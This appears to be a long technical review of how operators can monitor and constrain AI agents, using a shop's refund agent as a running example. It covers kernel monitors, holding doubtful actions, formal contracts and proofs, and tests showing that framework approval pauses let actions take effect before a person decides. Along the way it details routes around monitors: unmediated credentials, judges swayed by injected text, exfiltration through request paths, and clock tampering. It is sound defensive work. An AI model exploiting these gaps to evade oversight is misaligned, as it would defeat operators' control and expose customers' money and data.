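| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Main cost | Holds if the model is mistaken or manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | anything in the conversation | unpredictable | very little | no |
| Tool wrapper | the tool and its arguments | actions that do not use the tool | code for each tool | yes, for calls through it |
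| Gateway or proxy | requests that leave the machine | local changes and other ways out | routing and decryption | yes, if there is no other way out |
| Operating system | file, process and network operations | purpose, content, changes inside remote services | some speed, and exact rules | yes, if the kernel is intact |
| Resource | every request to that resource | what the agent did elsewhere | narrow credentials | yes, if the agent holds no stronger credential |

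### Observing an action and blocking it

A monitor may receive every action and still be unable to stop any of them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains how this happens in Linux, where added programs run at points in the kernel called hooks. A program attached to a security hook runs before an operation completes and can refuse it, while one attached to a tracepoint runs after the event and can only raise an alert. Galletta's system, BPFence, tracks which hook each event uses and rejects any policy that requires blocking an event the kernel can only observe. Its compiler thus implements Basin and colleagues' distinction between controllable and only-observable actions.

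According to Galletta, the widely used open-source product Falco only raises alerts. Tetragon, another such product, can block actions, but it judges each event by itself, so it could not enforce a rule like R3, which depends on what happened earlier. Galletta rewrote two rules from each product for BPFence, which then blocked the sample attacks and let harmless programs run. Seven further case studies, each with one attack program and one harmless program, had the same result, except that in one the policy only raised an alert. These are demonstrations more than tests, because Galletta assumes an attacker who does not try to get around the policy. On a web server, a policy that combined two of the case studies reduced throughput by 5.5%.

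Galletta includes the policy compiler in the trusted computing base. Zheng and colleagues exclude theirs, arguing that its bugs could weaken only the rules an agent sets for itself. But their compiler also processed the rules that constrained the agent in the 361 workplace tasks, so it belongs in the trusted computing base too.

Tallam uses "mediation" for being present at an action and evaluating it, and "enforcement" for blocking, changing or reversing it. By these definitions, a system can mediate every action without blocking any, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means. Observation without blocking is still useful. For example, the monitor for R3 must register that the agent has read a customer record, even though it never blocks the reading.

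In Tallam's five-plane architecture, the reasoning plane alone decides about each action. The other four planes carry out its decisions in the network, the credentials, the machine where the agent runs and the data the agent can reach. The reasoning plane follows the agent through seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record of what happened. Blocking is enough only up to the moment a tool call leaves the system. After that, somebody has to undo the effect, which is impossible for some actions, such as sending an email.

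Tallam states that the architecture leaves no point at which a violation could go undetected. This holds only if the agent's software exposes all seven points, and Tallam acknowledges that few systems expose the point where a plan is formed, although all expose the tool call. The evaluation used a simulated agent and simulated planes. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, the core always computed the right set of powers, and decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The check therefore adds negligible delay, but the experiment did not examine whether all of a real agent's actions would pass through it.

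### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Some actions are hard to judge when they first appear. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent that is setting up a software project and finds a guide with instructions to install a script that runs on every code commit. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but an attacker could use one too, so a monitor that has to decide immediately cannot tell whether the installation is safe.

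*Kairos* puts the agent in a small virtual machine whose only connections to the outside run through the monitor. The monitor saves a doubtful script in a copy of the project that only the agent can use, and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy forbids this, so the monitor blocks the attempt and discards the script, which never reached the real project.

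How long an action can wait depends on what the agent needs back. File changes can stay in the copy. A request that only returns a confirmation can wait while the agent works with a stand-in reply, but a request for a web page needs an immediate decision. This partly solves the problem Ligatti and colleagues raised about emails and their replies. At the shop, the monitor could hold a refund until the agent tries to send the customer a transaction number, which would still be made up at that point.

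When the policy cannot settle a case, the monitor holds the action while a separate language model decides whether to release it, based on the user's task, the trace and the origin of each value. A fixed rule cannot compare an action with what the user wanted, which is a good argument for giving models some part in the check. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. When the monitor instead refused every doubtful action, without holding it or consulting the model, the agent completed only 42.7% of those tasks, and the success rate of attacks did not measurably change.

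The judge reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. *Kairos* limits the damage by letting the judge release only actions that the policy has left open, never those it forbids. When an attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks that let a document direct the agent. The shop would create such a task if it told its agent to do whatever a customer's letter asks.

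However, the judge would not have helped the second M. Lind. If the shop had declared its customer database a trusted source, the policy would have released the €150 without consulting the judge, because the payment details came from that database.

These percentages reflect the decisions more than the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and an adapter passed the tool calls to the monitor, complete with names and arguments. A monitor at the real boundary would receive only file operations and network requests. Fewer rules can be written in those terms, so more decisions would be left to the judge. Each configuration also ran only once. The judge increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 17.7% in ordinary use and 33.6% under attack. Holding actions was a bigger drawback on open-ended tasks with attacks present, where the agent completed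 37.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent.

### Looking for routes that bypass the monitor

*Kairos* guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, assuming that effects can occur only through the monitored channels. Proofs about monitors usually rest on the same assumption, and the operator has to establish that it holds for their system. An estimate is not enough, as the withdrawn claim in *Governed MCP* shows. An operator can work through the following list to establish it.

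1. Start from effects instead of tools. For "money leaves the shop" or "customer data leaves the shop", list every program, account and person that can cause it. Include side effects, such as the note field on a refund.
2. Find every credential that the agent's machine can read, and write down what each one permits. A key left in a configuration file is a route.
3. Close all connections by default, then open only those that pass through a monitor. Include the ones that people think of as internal, such as logging and shared storage. *Kairos* lets traffic to the company that runs the model pass unchecked, and says so as an assumption.
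4. Look inside the services that act on the agent's behalf. Some of the harm that ActPlane missed happened in a database or an upload service after the request had left the agent's machine.
5. Attach each rule to a power, not to the name of an action. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could reach the same sum through several small credits. A rule about paying out value in any form covers both.
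6. Check that the monitor's memory follows the work. If the agent hands a task to another process, another agent or a later session, the fact that it has read a customer record must go along. Galletta had to add this to BPFence for processes that start other processes.
7. Find out what happens when the monitor starts, reloads its rules or fails. It should be running before the agent is, and actions should stop if it stops.
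8. For each point on the route, establish whether the monitor can block there or only report.
9. Compare the monitor's log with the records of the resource. On Tuesday the monitor allowed refunds of €550. If the payment provider's statement shows €610 and the staff issued no refunds that day, €60 left by a route that the monitor does not cover.

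## Stating the guarantee and proving the checking code

Once the shop has closed the routes around its monitor, it can state what the monitor guarantees. The claim "the agent cannot overspend" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify which payments count, over what period, or what has to work for it to be true. Anyone who states the guarantee as a theorem has to specify all three.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves such a theorem for agents that look for security holes in websites. The rule has to allow attacks on the client's own servers, which the client is paying for, but forbid the same requests when they are sent to somebody else's server.

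### A contract for a security-testing agent

In their example, a client's letter lets the agent test every subdomain of example.com. The agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, the two web methods meant for reading. It may not touch local files or start programs, it may send at most 10,000 requests, and it may report only to the operator's dashboard. The letter becomes a contract with eight parts:

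*C* = ⟨*S*, *Allow*, *Forbid*, *B*, *D*, *Res*, *cost*, *flows*⟩

| Part | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | permitted targets | addresses and ports that belong to example.com |
| *Allow* | permitted kinds of effect | GET and HEAD requests |
| *Forbid* | forbidden kinds, which override *Allow* | all file access and program starts |
| *Res*, *cost*, *B* | what to count, how much each event uses, the limit | requests, 1 per event, 10,000 |
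| *flows*, *D* | which data an event sends where, and which of these flows are permitted | vulnerability reports may go to the dashboard |

An event is one attempted effect. It records a class (network, file or program start), parameters such as the destination and the method, a time, and which agent made the attempt. An event *e* is admissible after a trace *τ* if it meets five conditions:

1. Scope: the target of *e* is in *S*.
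2. Allowed: *Allow* holds for the class and parameters of *e*.
3. Not forbidden: *Forbid* does not hold for them.
4. Budget: for every resource in *Res*, the cost of *e* plus the cost of all events in *τ* is at most the limit in *B*.
5. Disclosure: *D* permits every flow that *flows* lists for *e*.

A trace satisfies the contract, written *τ* ⊨ *C*, if each of its events was admissible after the events before it. The agent in the example proposes four requests:

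| Proposed request | Result of the check | Monitor | Requests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET to api.example.com | all five conditions hold | allows | 1 |
| HEAD to login.example.com | all five hold | allows | 2 |
| GET to api.example.com, which answers with a redirect to admin.example-corp.com | all five hold | allows | 3 |
| GET to admin.example-corp.com | scope fails | refuses | 3 |

The third request passes because its target is in scope, and the redirect is part of the server's response. Following the redirect takes a new request, which the monitor checks and refuses because example-corp.com is a different domain, despite its similar name. The refused request doesn't use any of the budget, because only allowed events enter the trace. An agent could therefore make any number of forbidden attempts without reaching a limit, so an operator who wants an alarm for repeated attempts has to add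 one.

### The proof

Let *P* be the sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let Run(*P*) be the realised trace, which contains the events that the monitor allowed. The theorem states that for every finite *P*,

Run(*P*) ⊨ *C*.

The proof is by induction on the length of *P*. If the agent has proposed nothing, the realised trace is empty, and an empty trace satisfies any contract because it contains no event that could violate it.

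Now suppose the claim holds for some sequence *P*₀, so that *τ*₀ = Run(*P*₀) satisfies *C*, and the agent proposes one more event *e*. If *e* is not admissible after *τ*₀, the monitor refuses it and the realised trace is still *τ*₀, which satisfies *C*. If *e* is admissible, the monitor allows it and the trace becomes *τ*₀ followed by *e*. Each event in *τ*₀ was admissible after the events before it, and adding *e* at the end does not change that. Since *e* is also admissible after *τ*₀, the longer trace satisfies *C*.

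In the example, *τ*₀ consists of the first three requests. The fourth fails the scope condition, so the realised trace stays at three events and still satisfies the contract.

The proof assumes nothing about the AI model. The theorem covers every finite sequence of proposals *P*, whether it comes from a careful model, a confused one, or one that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. It also covers a model that reads each refusal and tries something else, because that model's proposals still form a finite sequence.

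The argument is short because the monitor tests exactly the condition that defines satisfaction. The hard part is showing that a running system behaves like Run.

### Fitting the shop's rules into the contract

To treat R2, the daily cap, as a budget in euros, the shop would have to start a new contract every midnight or extend the definition, because budgets in this contract never reset. R1 needs an event field for the supervisor's approval, since *Allow* can test only the event itself. R3 depends on whether the agent has read a customer record earlier, and David and colleagues require such history to be put in the event's label or in an extended contract. If the shop chooses the label, the software that turns tool calls into events has to remember that the agent read a record, and an error in that software would break R3 even if the monitor were perfect.

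An operator may also want to combine contracts, such as the shop's own and one from its bank. The combined contract permits only what both permit and uses the smaller of each pair of limits. David and colleagues prove that any trace satisfying the combined contract satisfies both originals, provided that both count the same resources in the same way and use the same list of flows. The condition matters because the combined contract copies its counting rule from the first contract. Suppose the shop's contract comes first and has a limit of 5,000, counted in euros, while the bank's has a limit of 100,000, counted in cents, which is €1,000. The combined contract takes 5,000 as the smaller number and counts it in euros, so it allows five times as much as the bank does.

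### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about a mathematical function that receives a list of events. The theorem applies to a machine only if four conditions hold.

The monitor must compute the five conditions as defined, resist tampering and run every time. It must also handle one event at a time, as the function does. If two copies of the shop's agent each request a €100 refund when the total is €4,900, and the monitor checks both requests before it records either, both refunds go out and the total is €5,100.

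Mediation must be complete, which David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Refused effects must also be prevented from happening. If even one tool can reach the network without mediation, the assumption is false and the theorem gives no assurance about what that tool does. The assumption must still hold after each change to the running system, such as when an agent starts a helper agent.

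The software must extract events correctly. The contract distinguishes GET from POST, which the kernel cannot do for encrypted requests, so the check has to sit in a tool wrapper, a proxy or another place that handles the request before encryption. *S* contains addresses and ports, so a compiler must look up which addresses belong to example.com. The result can become outdated, because the domain's owner can later point it somewhere else.

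Finally, the disclosure condition covers only the flows that the system declares. The network event has no field for the path or content of a request. Suppose the website under test belongs to an attacker, and the agent writes its findings about another of the client's servers into the path of a GET request to that site. The target is in scope, the method is allowed and no flow was declared, so the request passes and the contract is satisfied, even though the attacker receives the findings.

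David and colleagues state these assumptions and count the contract as part of the trusted computing base. They present a formal model but no working monitor or measurements. They conclude that trust moves from the AI model to a small enforcement barrier. That is fair, provided the barrier includes the software that extracts events, which may well be larger than the five checks.

### Why a proof checked in Lean does not settle them

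Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs, and whose small core checks every step. When Lean accepts the enforcement theorem, the induction is very unlikely to have a gap. This is valuable because people overlook cases in proofs on paper.

But Lean checks only what follows from the definitions. In this development a trace is a list and the monitor is a function on lists. Nothing in the files refers to the proxy on the shop's server, so Lean cannot check whether the proxy computes that function or whether a forgotten key lets a script bypass it. It also cannot check whether *S* is the set of servers the client meant. Where the mediation assumption appears by name in the Lean files, the lemma proves only that if safe states guarantee mediation, then this safe state has it. Somebody still has to examine the deployment to establish that safe states guarantee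 mediation.

A buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified in Lean" should therefore ask to see the theorem's statement and how its definitions relate to the product, because both need more scrutiny than the proof itself.

### Authorised actions in a world that changes

The contract treats an approval as a fact that comes with the event, but such a fact can go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps Oma renew her passport. The agent notes that her draft is complete, but she then changes a required entry. The note stays in the agent's context and remains true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one.

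Their semantics distinguishes between whether a claim is reliable and whether the system is justified in relying on it. A claim is reliable if accepted domain knowledge, the sources and the messages in the agent's context all support it. To act on the claim, the system also needs current evidence and the required authority, and the resulting change to the world must be permitted. A guard checks all this before each step that the system controls. At the shop, a supervisor might approve a €320 refund for a cancelled order at 11:00, and the customer might reinstate the order at 11:10. R1 as written would still allow the refund at 11:15. The guard would refuse it if the policy treats the reinstatement as invalidating the approval.

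Alglave and Cousot prove that the policy allows every system-controlled step in a guarded run if three conditions hold. Anything the guard accepts must pass the checks, passing the checks must imply that the policy allows the step, and the event records must match what the components did. The third condition is close to requiring that events be extracted correctly.

The policy here governs which actions the system may take. Alglave and Cousot say explicitly that it is not an invariant, meaning a statement that stays true of the world at every moment. Suppose the shop wants "no customer gets the same money back twice" to be an invariant. The monitor allows one refund for the coat, backed by a warehouse scan. The next day the customer's bank reverses the original card payment, and the customer has the money twice. The statement is now false, even though every action the agent took was authorised.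 Proving an invariant requires showing that it holds at the start and that every later step preserves it, including steps by customers, staff and banks, which a monitor in front of the agent does not control.

The semantics also defines precisely what a guard must observe. A guard that never accepts a bad step can accept a step only if it is acceptable in every state of the world consistent with the guard's observations. An email from "M. Lind" could be from either of two customers with that name, so a guard that observes only the email must refuse to pay either of them. If it also observes the warehouse scan, it can pay the right one. Finding the smallest sufficient set of observations is NP-complete, so no known fast method always succeeds, but a designer can compare a handful of candidates by hand.

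The application's developers must supply the domain knowledge, the meaning of messages, the policy and the set of possible worlds. Adding worlds can only make the guard stricter, but if the set omits a situation that can occur, the guard may accept a step that is wrong in that situation. A shop that had not considered that two customers might share a name would have omitted such a world.

### Must governance provably coincide with execution?

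*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It draws one boundary around everything a system can do and another around everything its rules cover. Anything the system can do that the rules don't cover is risk, and a rule about something the system cannot do is "theater". McCann calls governance coterminous when the two boundaries are identical, and proposes testing whether an operator can prove that they are. If the operator cannot, McCann considers both failures "structurally inevitable".

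The design behind the test is sound. Programs may only compute and produce directives, which are structured requests for an effect, and a single component checks each directive and carries it out. The argument for complete coverage is also good. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways to act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unchecked is 63%. An attacker would deliberately look for the gap.

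The either-or test claims too much, however, because a missing proof does not create a gap. A small system with one tool and no other connection may be completely covered even if nobody has proved it. Its operator can't be sure of the coverage but isn't exposed. McCann also argues that nobody can add such a guarantee to an existing system, but an operator can put an existing agent into a virtual machine whose only exits run through a monitor, as *Kairos* does. This changes where the agent runs, but its program can still mix computation with requests for effects.

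McCann's proof does not meet the test for a deployed system either. The companion paper, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026), describes 454 theorems about the system of McCann's own company, checked in the proof assistant Rocq. The proof assumes, among other things, that the running software implements the model faithfully and that there are no hidden effects. The second assumption is close to what an operator would want to find out. In the model, no effect can escape because a program can express effects only as directives, but the proof does not show that this is true of the machine running the software.

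The central safety property is also weaker than its description suggests. It uses a flag that starts as false, and it permits input or output only while the flag is true. In the published definition, any governance check sets the flag to true, whatever the result, and nothing sets it back. So a program that is denied permission to read a customer record and then pays out €5,000 satisfies the property. McCann's pipeline does not behave like this, because it runs four checks before every directive and performs nothing if one of them fails. But the main theorem does not guarantee this behaviour, which comes from how the pipeline is built, and the theorem would also be true of a much worse pipeline. A separate theorem shows that a denied directive causes no input or output.

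The other half of the claim, that no rule is theater, rests on a proof that the system can carry out any computation. But a system that can do that may still be unable to send a fax, and a rule about faxes would then be theater, because it would govern an action the system cannot take. A short check that rejects any rule mentioning an action the system lacks would be enough to exclude such rules, without any theory of computation.

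McCann concedes that a system with coterminous boundaries will enforce a bad policy faithfully. The test is still useful as a comparison between the effects the shop's agent can produce and the effects the shop's rules cover. The shop already listed the effects its agent can produce when it searched for routes around the monitor. The comparison doesn't require Rocq, and the shop should repeat it whenever it adds a tool.

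### Proofs that reach the code

All the theorems so far are about models. Connecting a model to the running program takes separate work, which two well-known projects did in different ways.

The seL4 project proved the code itself correct. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart and controls which of them may communicate. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel can protect one program's data from another program. Those results still assume correct hardware and do not rule out leaks through timing.

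In the shop, a kernel like this would strongly isolate the monitor from the agent, but its proofs would not cover whether the monitor adds up refunds correctly. The proofs also take the configuration as given, so if an engineer grants the agent direct network access, the kernel will allow it.

Amazon's Cedar is closer to the shop's needs because it is a language for writing access rules. A program queries Cedar to check whether a given user may take a given action. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes a compact model of the language in Lean and properties proved about it, such as that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Customers run a separate version written in Rust, a language suited to fast production code. To check that the two versions agree, the developers run both on large numbers of random inputs and compare the answers. Work on the proofs uncovered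 4 bugs in the part that checks policies for errors, and random testing uncovered 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

The proof therefore covers the model, while the Rust program is checked by extensive testing. This takes less work than proving the code, and the developers can keep making the program faster without redoing the proofs. But the tests could miss an input for which the model and the program give different results. Cedar also evaluates only the requests it receives. If the shop's software fails to send a request, or sends the wrong customer number, Cedar's check does not help.

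*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate, and found 16 bugs that remained after verification. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The study is old and covers only three systems, so its proportions can't be assumed to hold for today's software, but it gives good reason to look first at the interface code and the specifications. In an agent monitor, the interface code extracts events and carries out allowed calls, and the specification is the text of the policy.

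In a 2026 example, McCann wrote a formal specification of how the company's software grants permissions, then had a test program generate random requests and compare the specification's decisions with the software's. They differed on the 188th request, where the specification allowed the agent to run a command and the software refused. One part of the software required a permission called "compute.exec", but the list of permissions in another part contained only "compute.code.execute". Earlier tests missed the error because they checked each part separately, and each was consistent by itself.

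The error caused a wrong refusal, so the software was not transparent, but it let no forbidden action through. In a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, a mismatch of names could let one through, for instance if a rule forbids "payment.refund" and the tool reports "payments.refund".

McCann reports no disagreement in more than 70,000 random tests after the repair. These tests cover seven properties with 10,000 inputs each, and only one property directly compares the decisions to allow or deny. The paper is also unclear about what the tests ran on. It describes the method as a comparison with the production software, but lists as a limitation that the tests used a reference interpreter and not that software directly. McCann calls the approach the evidentiary standard of seL4, but the seL4 team published a proof about the C code, which is stronger evidence than agreement on random inputs.

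### A template for stating a guarantee

A guarantee that somebody else can check has four parts.

- Property: the rule, in terms of actions that the monitor can prevent.
- Scope: which agents, tools, accounts, software versions and period it covers, and which similar cases it leaves out.
- Assumptions: everything that must be true for the property to hold.
- Evidence: for each assumption, what supports it, of what kind, and from what date.

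The last part, the evidence, matters most because an assumption may rest on a proof, a test, an inspection or somebody's word, and the reader needs to know which. If the evidence is missing, the entry should read "none", which is more useful than leaving the assumption out.

For R2, the shop's property could read: "The agent issues no refund that would take the day's total above €5,000." The scope is every refund in money by the three copies of the agent through the payment provider, under version 12 of the monitor. Staff refunds at the till count towards the total once the till reports them, but the guarantee covers neither them nor vouchers. The shop might then fill in the assumptions like this:

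| Assumption | Evidence the shop could give |
|---|---|
| The rule says what the shop means | The finance manager read it and agreed with the result in ten worked cases |
| The monitor computes the rule correctly | A proof about a model of the rule, and random comparison of the code with the model |
| It checks and records each refund as one step | A database transaction, and a test with simultaneous requests |
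| Every agent refund passes through it | A list of all credentials that can pay, and a daily comparison with the provider's statement |
| The amount it checks is the amount paid | An inspection showing that the monitor itself builds the payment request from the checked fields |
| The total survives a restart | A test that restarts the monitor in the middle of a day |
| The clock is right | None yet |

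For R3 the table would need more rows, because that rule also depends on the address file and on a complete list of the ways the agent can send data out. The row for the clock shows that the shop next needs to protect the clock from tampering. If the agent or an attacker can move the clock past midnight, the total resets to zero and the agent can pay out another €5,000 on the same day.

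## Testing whether the controls stop what they claim to stop

Some of the evidence in the shop's table for R2 comes from tests, and a test of an enforcement layer is only useful if it checks what the layer is meant to do. If a supervisor clicks "reject" and the screen shows "refund rejected", the tester knows only that the screen works, and has to check the payment provider's records to find out whether the refund was paid.

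In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks in this way. A framework is a software library for building agents that calls the model, runs the tools and keeps track of the work. Most frameworks let a developer pause an agent until a person approves a sensitive action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. A developer at the shop would probably build R1 on an approval pause. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its basic tests are small programs that others can rerun without access to a model.

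### Four promises and how to test them

Khan tests four promises:

1. Between a pause and the person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action still happens at most once.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

No framework makes these promises explicitly. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and developers' advice to each other. He therefore describes a failure as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug. All four promises are safety properties, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them.

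An action "takes effect" when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the payment provider accepts a refund. Computation before that moment doesn't count. This definition gives every test a yes-or-no result.

For each promise, Khan wrote a probe, a minimal program that runs inside the framework. Ordinary functions replace the model's decisions, and the tool adds a line to a log instead of sending or paying anything. He decided in advance what would count as a violation, then checked whether the log lines came before or after the pause, the decision or the stop.

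The probes need no AI model because the framework determines when a tool runs and what a pause holds back. Using a model would make the results vary from run to run. It could also hide a fault, because if nothing happened during a pause, the tester couldn't tell whether the control had worked or the model hadn't attempted anything.

| Framework | Approval and rejection (1, 2) | At most once (3) | Cancellation (4) | Timeout (4) |
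|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| LangGraph.js | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| CrewAI | no such gate | not tested | fails | action lands before the late report |

"Fails" means that at least one probe found a violation. CrewAI requests human feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no approval gate that could fail. All five frameworks with an approval gate violated the first two promises. Two of the timeout failures, in the Python version of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, involve a deadline set from outside, because those releases have no time limit for a whole run.

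Where the frameworks differ, at least one provides the promised control, which shows that it is feasible. Three frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it on resuming, while both versions of LangGraph rerun a step from its beginning, as its documentation states. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a kind of tool that it cannot interrupt, which is inconvenient for the developer but better than a time limit that doesn't work.

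### How often actions escape the pause

Because a probe can show that a fault exists but not how often it would occur, Khan connected four real models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times, on three tasks he chose to bring out the fault. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. The share ranged from 0% with DeepSeek's model to 44% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the same test found 121 such escapes in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

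In the traces that Khan examined, the action had taken effect before the framework returned control to anyone who could make a decision, so a quicker supervisor would not have prevented these escapes. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

The tasks were chosen to produce the fault, so the rate of 215 in 1,200 does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Khan also recorded what GPT-4o and Claude requested in τ-bench, a benchmark of shop and airline customer-service conversations written by other researchers. Of 431 turns in which a model used tools, 71 included an action that would need approval. The pattern behind the 215 escapes never appeared, but a more serious variant appeared in nine of the 71, all with GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced the ones he used, and they may produce these patterns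 more or less often.

Public reports give some further support. Khan searched the pages where users report problems with the six frameworks and found 13 incidents that directly showed one of these controls failing. Five concerned approvals, six concerned repeated work after a resume, and two concerned cancellation. However, none of them describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. The five approval reports show that the frameworks mishandled several pending approvals, a related fault with a less serious result. The number of runs without a report is unknown, so the 13 incidents can't show how often these controls fail. An operator might also never notice that an action took effect before it was rejected.

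Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent but still worth closing. He compares the controls with the emergency stop on an industrial robot, which engineers require because an accident would be severe, even if the button is rarely pressed. This is a good argument for payments and emails, which nobody can recall. It is weaker for an agent that edits files under version control, because a person can undo a change the pause failed to stop.

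### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A wrapper of about 20 lines around the tool submits the action and carries it out only if the gate replies "release". Each submission gives the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
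2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

At the shop, the €320 refund would arrive with a key made from the order number. The gate would hold it at 10:40 and release it when the supervisor approved it at 11:15. If the framework then repeated the step, the gate would reject the second submission because it had the same key. A key that changed with every attempt would let the duplicate through. If two separate refunds on one order shared a key, the gate would wrongly reject the second, but somebody would probably notice.

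Khan placed the gate outside the frameworks because their own scheduling causes the fault. He accepts that a framework could build in a sound gate, but its maintainers would have to keep it sound through every update, and an operator using three frameworks would depend on three such fixes. With the gate in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate covers only actions that pass through it, so in some tests he also blocked every other network connection. A tool without a wrapper then produced an error instead of an unchecked action.

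The gate's guarantees are narrower than the four promises might suggest. The wrapper declares whether an action needs approval, so it is part of the trusted computing base. If it marks the €320 refund as routine, the gate releases the refund without approval. The "at most once" promise also allows a refund never to be paid. If the refund tool crashes after the release but before it pays, the gate will reject the next attempt as a duplicate. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall an action it has released, so a refund released just before a cancellation can still arrive after it.

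A held action may also wait indefinitely. The shop could then break R4 while keeping all four promises. Khan tested a small additional program that rejects a held action after a deadline, so a forgotten refund at least ends in a visible refusal.

### What he proved, what he tested, and two defects

The proofs concern a mathematical model of the gate's decision rules. One tool proved the required properties for requests that arrive one at a time. A second checked every possible order of events for up to four runs with three actions each, about 75 million states, and found no violation. A third proved that the properties hold for any number of runs and actions.

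Khan tested whether the program matched the model, much as Amazon's engineers did for Cedar. He ran the same random sequences through both, 12 million operations in all, and their results never differed. For two runs with two actions each, he compared all 14,580 possible steps. Another tool checked the real program with two threads competing for it. He describes this as evidence from testing, not a proof about the code.

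To check that these tests could fail, he also planted five errors in the program, one at a time, such as swapping the answers for "approve" and "reject". The comparison of every step caught four, and the test with competing threads caught the fifth. A tester at the shop can easily do the same by removing the €200 limit from a copy of the monitor and confirming that the test for R1 then fails.

The work exposed two defects in the gate, the first through random testing. Suppose the €320 refund is waiting for a supervisor and the software submits it again, marked as needing no approval. The early version of the gate released the refund but left the first submission waiting, so a later approval would have released it a second time. Exploring all the states of the model revealed the second defect. When a rejection arrived after the release, the gate recorded the action as both released and rejected,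 so anyone checking the log could have concluded that the shop never paid the refund. Khan fixed both defects and added tests for them. Elsewhere in the preprint he names two different defects, involving keys reused across runs and the clearing of old records, so the history of the program is not entirely clear.

In 20 τ-bench conversations, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, with a maximum of 3.3. The test approved every action automatically, so these figures exclude the time a supervisor would take. In a separate load test, the typical delay rose to between 7 and 11 milliseconds when the gate saved each decision to disk before replying, so that the record would survive a crash. The gate released all 20 legitimate writes in the conversations. In 8 of the 20 conversations, the agent completed its task in only one of the two runs, sometimes the one with the gate and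 sometimes the one without. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small loss in task completion.

### Other faults to look for

The facts behind an action can change after the monitor has checked them but before the action runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to measure it in AI agents. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and joining the check and the use into one tool call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that follow-up work found the same fault in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers.

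A monitor that refuses every action whose circumstances have changed will block some actions needlessly, because many changes don't matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses paired scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't. At the shop, one test could reinstate the cancelled order after the supervisor approves its refund, and the paired test could change only the customer's phone number. The monitor should block the first refund and allow the second. The paper also cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

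Rules can disappear when a system restarts or shortens a long conversation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for the program around a model, each with a test. One requires the program to reload the rules from their source after it replaces an old conversation with a summary, instead of relying on the summary to contain them. When Joshi applied the list to their own program, 11 items held, 14 did not, and five, including the one about summaries, remained untested. One of the 14 was the stop control, whose central rule, that no new tool call starts after a stop, had passed earlier tests, but another part of the item failed. The 14 failures are more convincing than the 11 passes because builders who grade their own work have little reason to invent failures.

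To test restarts, Khan killed the gate mid-run and started it again. It still refused actions it had already released and actions from cancelled runs. The gate does not save actions awaiting approval, but it holds them again if the software resubmits them. Khan also reported a fault to LangGraph's maintainers in which the same crash caused a repeated action on one computer but not on another, so a restart test that passes on a developer's laptop is weak evidence about the shop's server.

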